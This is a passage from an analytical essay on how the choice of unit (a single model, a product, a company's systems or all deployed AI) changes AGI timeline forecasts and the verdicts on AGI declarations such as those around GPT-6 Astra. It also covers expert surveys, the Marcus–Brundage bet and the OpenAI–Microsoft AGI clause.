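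Another version of the question concerns full automation of labour, which requires that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", again better and more cheaply than people. A separate machine for each occupation would be enough, even if the machines had not yet been built or connected to each other.

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
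| Year with a 10% chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 |
| Year with a 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

The 69-year gap is odd, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The unit can't easily explain the gap, because both versions refer to "unaided machines" and neither requires a single machine. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but suggest it may be a framing effect, meaning that people answer the same question differently when it is worded differently. Also, only the task version included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupation version, people had to predict when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

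Grace and colleagues tested one framing effect directly. They gave half the respondents a probability and asked for the year, and gave the other half a year and asked for the probability. For the task version of the question, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Researchers could measure the effect of the unit in the same way, by asking half the respondents about "machines" and the other half about "a single machine", but nobody seems to have tried this.

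The answers date from October 2023, and this seems to be the latest survey in the series. They are now more useful as evidence about wording than as forecasts.

An earlier survey from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, defined a high-level machine intelligence in the singular, as one that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The survey by Grace and colleagues differs in the unit, the share of work and the standard of performance, so comparing the two surveys' forecast dates does not isolate the effect of the unit.

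Newer work also uses the singular. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as "a commercially available AI system" that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave 2050 as the midpoint for when it would, and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047.

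A routed product that a company sells under one name would presumably count as one commercially available system. An open market of agents might not count, since nobody sells the market as a whole. The panel settles the question by agreement, so its members would have to decide what counts as one system.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* mentions a group of forecasters whose median was 2030 for "AIs being better than humans at every cognitive task". The twenty-year difference should not be attributed to the plural "AIs", because the forecasters were different people and the AI Futures Project itself describes their timelines as fairly aggressive.

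### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the tasks, which include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

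The rules don't require one system to do all the tasks, but the tasks "should not be performed by 10 completely separate systems". They allow some tailoring, perhaps $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, because people also need preparation before they can write a great screenplay. One model in eight different harnesses would therefore probably qualify, and so might two systems that did four tasks each. Eight unrelated specialist systems would be fewer than ten, but they would go against the spirit of the rule, which is to exclude systems built from scratch for a single task. The judges may also rule on how general the successful systems are.

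Marcus has applied a stricter unit, the single system, to the same tasks. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Marcus's forecast that "No single system will solve more than 4" of them by the end of 2025. If one system can do four of the tasks and another can do a different four, a forecast in those words would be correct, but the same results could lose Marcus the bet.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. That was a small group, and AI has since improved so much that the figure is a poor guide to the current odds.

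Marcus returned to the ten tasks in September 2026 when disputing a claim that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

### Units in timeline models

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts more specific milestones. One is the Automated Coder, which its *AI Futures Model* (2025) summarises as "full automation of coding". *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than "stop using AIs for software engineering". The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), uses the singular instead of the plural "AIs", describing "an AI for which the leading AI company" would make that choice.

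The switch probably matters very little. A company with five specialised coding models would still be choosing between its engineers and all the AI it uses, so the unit is all of the company's AI in either case. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved the median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026, and the project's timelines had shortened slightly again by August.

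But the original forecasting model predicted the milestone from time horizons, which the evaluation group METR uses to measure the length of software tasks that a single AI model can complete. If a company's AIs can do more together than the best of them can do alone, a forecast based on time horizons will tend to put the milestone too late.

The project's later milestone, superintelligence, means "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". This definition doesn't specify whether a single model or a system of many models must meet that standard.

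In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of one AI, which can work separately or together. Amodei allows that the AI might itself involve several interacting models, but each copy has to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Adding copies lets the country do more work, but not more kinds of work. The phrase would suit a network of specialists better than the definition does, since most geniuses in a real country are brilliant at only one thing.

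Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 use two different units. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), one forecast was that AIs wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. A journal judges the paper, so any number of models could have worked on it. Another forecast was about the time horizon on software tasks, which is measured for a single model. By August, Cotra had decided that the first forecast was wrong, though less clearly than it had seemed, and that the second was too conservative.

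Charts that combine forecasts hide these differences. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots Kokotajlo, Amodei, Cotra, Metaculus and others under one definition: "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". FutureSearch admits that this is a stretch for some of them. Unlike the shared definition, the Metaculus question excludes a collection of specialists. The chart still serves its main purpose of showing whether each forecaster's date has moved earlier or later, as long as each forecaster has kept the same definition.

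### Two dates from the same expectations

Suppose two forecasters agree on ten tasks that an AGI must be able to do. They also agree on how the technology will develop:

| End of year | Tasks that at least one system can do | Most tasks that any one system can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 5 | 3 |
| 2026 | 8 | 5 |
| 2027 | 10 | 7 |
| 2028 | 10 | 9 |
| 2029 | 10 | 10 |

The first forecaster thinks AGI will have arrived when AI systems can together do all ten tasks, and answers 2027. The second requires one system to do all ten, and answers 2029. They agree on every number in the table, so no evidence about AI progress would bring their answers together. A survey that averaged their answers would report 2028, which neither of them predicted.

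With the threshold lowered to eight tasks, as in the Marcus–Brundage bet, both forecasters would give earlier dates but still disagree. The first would answer 2026 and the second 2028.

A third forecaster might accept a network, but only once someone has connected the systems and shown that the dispatcher works. This forecaster's date can't be earlier than 2027, and it could be later than 2029 if reliable dispatch turned out to be harder than training one model to do everything.

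The first two could discover the misunderstanding by each giving two dates, one for each unit. If they gave the same two dates, they would know that they disagreed only about what to call AGI.

The gap may be shorter than two years for some tasks. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a single model overtook Land's combination of models in less than six months. But those puzzles are all of one kind. The harder Metaculus question combines conversation with building a model car, and the gap between separate systems doing each task and a single system doing both could be much longer.

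## How the unit changes declared milestones

Unlike forecasters, who have to define AGI in advance, people who announce its arrival often don't define it. An announcement is hard to evaluate without knowing what the speaker is calling an AGI, by what definition and on what evidence. The first of these, the unit, is often the hardest to identify, because speakers switch between a model, a product and the state of the whole industry.

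### The 2023 claim for language models

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the AI researcher Peter Norvig published an essay announcing that AGI had arrived. According to Musser's September 2026 Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, they based this on the ability of large language models to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Their unit was the single model, and each good language model was supposed to qualify on its own.

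Their definition concerns breadth, not skill. Agüera y Arcas treats the two as separate dimensions, describing a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow and the first language models as general, though barely articulate. Morris and colleagues make the same distinction and rated the ChatGPT of 2023 an Emerging AGI. The two groups seem to have agreed about what the models could do and disagreed mainly about whether such a low level of performance should be called AGI without a qualifier like "Emerging".

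Language models also train on one narrow task, predicting the next word, much as chess programs train on chess. Agüera y Arcas thinks this task is special because doing it well requires a lot of knowledge about the world. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess, but Agüera y Arcas says language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning.

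Musser adds that current models can call on other computational modules to make up for their weaknesses. This raises the question of whether to credit the model or the larger system. The 2023 claim doesn't depend on the answer, because the models were said to be general before they had such help. For later claims, an examiner could remove a module and test the model without it. If the model does arithmetic slowly and makes mistakes without its calculator, the calculator was improving its performance. But if it can't draw at all without its image generator, only the larger system had that ability.

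Under this definition, patchwork AGI, in which no member is generally capable alone, could hardly occur. If mastering language is enough for AGI, any network that uses a good language model as its dispatcher already contains an AGI, and the other members are its tools.

Other researchers have stricter standards. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read less and would learn better. A network of many models would presumably be even further from this than one model. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a research field, had been using GPT-6 Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though it did them faster. That is a reasonable objection if AGI requires a creative spark, which Goertzel thinks Astra lacks. It is weaker against an economic definition, since employers pay for speed.

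### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) notes that the company wasn't officially calling Astra AGI. Although Brockman spoke at an official briefing and ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," the declaration was therefore one executive's opinion.

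Brockman treated the model as the unit when he said of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model." He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said he thought AI would cross most people's threshold for AGI somewhere around Astra, though it might be the previous model or the next one. He also said that OpenAI wanted to build "one AGI, one system, one unified stack" for both personal and working life, which makes the unit a product. Asked whether Astra was a model release or a product release, he said that the two blur together but that it was mainly a model release.

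Brockman's view of memory fits a system better than a model. The interviewer wondered whether AGI would require a model that keeps learning, as opposed to one that writes things down. Brockman considered this a detail. He cared whether "a system" could learn from its user and adapt, and he was impressed by how far written notes had taken AI. But notes are stored outside the weights, so if they count as learning, the learner is the model together with its files, not the weights alone.

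The word "era" avoids the problem because an era is a period, not a machine. The AGI era could begin with one model, a company's products or thousands of agents trading services. According to Fortune (2026), Brockman said that AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of one big moment. Tomašev and colleagues expect something similar of AGI as a "state of affairs", although they were describing a network and Brockman was describing a series of improving models.

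Brockman doesn't seem to have said which definition he was using, so reporters supplied one. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the Charter's definition, under which "systems" outperform people at "most" economically valuable work. Fortune gave OpenAI's definition as "an automated system" that can do all such work at least as well as people. Franzen's readers could therefore count several specialised systems towards AGI, while Fortune's readers would expect one system that can do all of this work.

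### The evidence for Astra

Brockman's main evidence was computer use, which, according to Fortune, he thought could mark the start of the AGI era. Until recently, developers had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted a model to use. Astra can work with a screen, mouse and keyboard, which Brockman calls almost a universal connector. Fried reports that Astra can lay out a circuit board in the design program KiCad, build a 3D city in the game engine Unity and draft a tax return.

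This makes a single model a more plausible candidate for AGI, since it can do work that might otherwise have required several specialised agents. KiCad does part of the work, but human engineers use it too, so it seems fair to treat it as a tool rather than part of the AI. Brockman also told Stratechery that many of the instructions OpenAI had written for earlier models made Astra perform worse. If that continues, the harness may contribute less to some results than it used to.

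The benchmark scores in OpenAI's launch post don't all describe the same system. OpenAI ran the tests in its research environment or through its API, and says ChatGPT may respond slightly differently because its tools and system prompt differ. For a coding test called FrontierCode, it added instructions similar to those in its coding product. It also reported the best score for each test at any level of reasoning effort. An ordinary user has to choose a level before seeing the result, so this is like having a dispatcher that always picks the best level in advance.

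In OpenAI's own comparison, one of Anthropic's Claude models outscored Astra on five of the tests and combined indexes. The largest gap was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and Astra 57.2%. If the best available model had been used for each test, no result would have risen by as much as eight points, so choosing all deployed models as the unit instead of Astra would make little difference. The comparison also means that if these scores make Astra an AGI, Fable 5.1 is probably one too.

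### Huang and Altman

Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to Astra by posting that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* compared the claim with his earlier ones. In March, Huang had based the same claim on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, and had said that an AI could run a $1 billion company, though not Nvidia. In August, he told investors that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks and that the milestone was senseless.

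Huang changed his unit from agents to a model within six months. OpenClaw is software that people run with models from various companies, so its success is evidence about a harness and the models inside it. Its popularity shows that people want such agents, but it doesn't show that the agents are general. "AGI for certain tasks" is close to a contradiction, unless Huang meant that different AI systems had each reached human level at different things. Nvidia made the more than 100,000 processors that OpenAI used to train Astra, and it would benefit from enthusiasm about AGI whichever unit people had in mind.

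Only days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to ainauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release*, which repeats a summary from the Guardian. He had made similar remarks before. Fortune (2025) quotes him telling CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term", and Windows Central quotes him saying on a podcast that "we never defined that". The last remark is odd if "we" means OpenAI, whose Charter has contained a definition since 2018. But the Charter doesn't specify whether the systems in that definition have to qualify together or separately, so Altman's complaint is partly right.

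### The AGI Society's evaluation

The AGI Society, which has a conference and journal on the subject, examined Brockman's and Huang's claims a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It also says researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compared Astra's results with many of the tests proposed since Turing's, including Nilsson's employment test and the ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet.

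The AGI Society took Astra alone as the unit. Its example is the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI announced a solution within days of the two declarations. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. In October, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) included Navier–Stokes among the problems that OpenAI's internal experiments had proved. The AGI Society counted the result as evidence of what OpenAI was developing, but warned that abilities shown across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

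That is clearly right for a claim about "this model", because formalising a long proof, though difficult, isn't the same as finding one. If the claim were about OpenAI's systems together, the result would count in full, and the two models would be a small network in which one finds proofs and the other checks them. The stronger model might also be able to do everything Astra can. If so, the better candidate for AGI was a single model that the public couldn't use, and AGI may have existed before the launch that supposedly marked its arrival.

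The AGI Society was less strict elsewhere. In its comparison table, the entry for the Turing test is "Prior GPT evidence", so an earlier model's result stands in for Astra's. Astra could very likely do what its predecessors did, so this inference is safer than crediting it with a stronger model's proof. But developers sometimes make a model worse at one thing while improving it at others, as Artificial Analysis found with Astra, so an evaluation that takes Astra as its unit should ideally repeat the old tests.

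### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

At the briefing, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, which for several years could have affected a great deal of money. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account in which Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

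*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, so the companies needed a way to tell when it did. One attempt was the profit criterion of about $100 billion, which they had agreed on by 2023.

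In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI the company made. OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 and would include models made after AGI. In February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement, which Willison quotes, that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for recognising it hadn't changed.

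Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman's answer in September supports them. By then OpenAI couldn't reduce its payments by declaring AGI, which removes one reason to distrust the declaration, but apparently no panel remained to check it.

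### How a panel might have judged a network

The panel doesn't seem to have ruled on anything, and the companies didn't explain in their announcements what test it would use, so we can only infer how it would have treated a network.

Suppose OpenAI had declared a network of forty specialist models to be AGI. If the contract still defined AGI by the profit criterion, the panel would have had little reason to ask whether the network was one system, since profits add up across products. If the panel had used the Charter's wording, it would have had to choose between the collective and distributive readings, and that choice alone could have decided the outcome.

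The two companies would probably have argued for different units. OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding of AGI, so it had a reason to count all its systems together. Microsoft had a reason to insist that a single model pass every test. Their dispute would have been about what they had agreed to, which is a legal question, whereas the panel's expertise would presumably have been in AI.

A patchwork AGI of agents from many companies would have been even harder to fit into the contract. The panel could only verify a declaration by OpenAI, and OpenAI could hardly claim a market as its own AGI if it supplied perhaps a quarter of the agents. General capability could then have existed in the economy for years without triggering the clause.

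The October 2025 agreement also set compute thresholds for "the models" if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared it. These thresholds were well above the scale of computing used to train the leading models of the time, but OpenAI didn't publish the figures or explain how the companies would measure them. If the thresholds applied to each model separately, as the wording suggests, a network of models could have exceeded them in total without any single model doing so.

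For example, suppose the limit was 10²⁷ operations of training, and Microsoft trained ten specialists with 2 × 10²⁶ operations each. Together, the ten would have used twice the limit, but each would have used only a fifth of it. If Microsoft had trained the same ten as experts inside one mixture-of-experts model, they would have counted as a single model by Sun and colleagues' criterion, and that model would have exceeded the limit. Running a thousand copies of a finished model wouldn't have added any training.

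A limit on the combined training of all the models in a product would close this gap. But if a product could call on fifty small models, the training of all fifty would count toward the limit, even if the product rarely used more than two. The contract may have addressed this problem in terms that the companies never published.

### Verdicts by unit

The people who made these claims didn't say how the claims would apply to other units, so the verdicts below are inferences. "Model" means one set of weights in a basic harness, and in the 2026 rows it means Astra. The 2026 verdicts are as of September.

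| Milestone and standard | Model | Product | Company's systems together | All deployed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2023, as an open-ended range of abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AGI in 2026, by the Charter's definition | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown, but closest |
| A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 | No (62.7%) | Yes (99.9%) | Yes | Yes |
| Solving the Navier–Stokes problem | No | No | Yes | No |
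| AGI by the profit criterion | Can't be measured | Not shown | Not shown | Doesn't apply |

The verdict on the 2023 claim is the same for every unit because the claim requires little of a single model, and any larger unit that contains a general model is also general. The verdict on the Charter's definition also changes little from unit to unit, because the definition is demanding and adding more of OpenAI's software doesn't help with physical work. All deployed AI, taken as one unit, comes closest to meeting the definition because it includes driverless taxis and warehouse robots.

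A wider unit isn't always more capable. OpenAI's systems together had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, but deployed AI as a whole had not, because OpenAI hadn't yet released the model that found the proof. The profit criterion depends on a company's profits, so nobody can measure how much a set of weights has earned apart from the product that uses it, and earnings from other companies' AI wouldn't have counted towards OpenAI's total.
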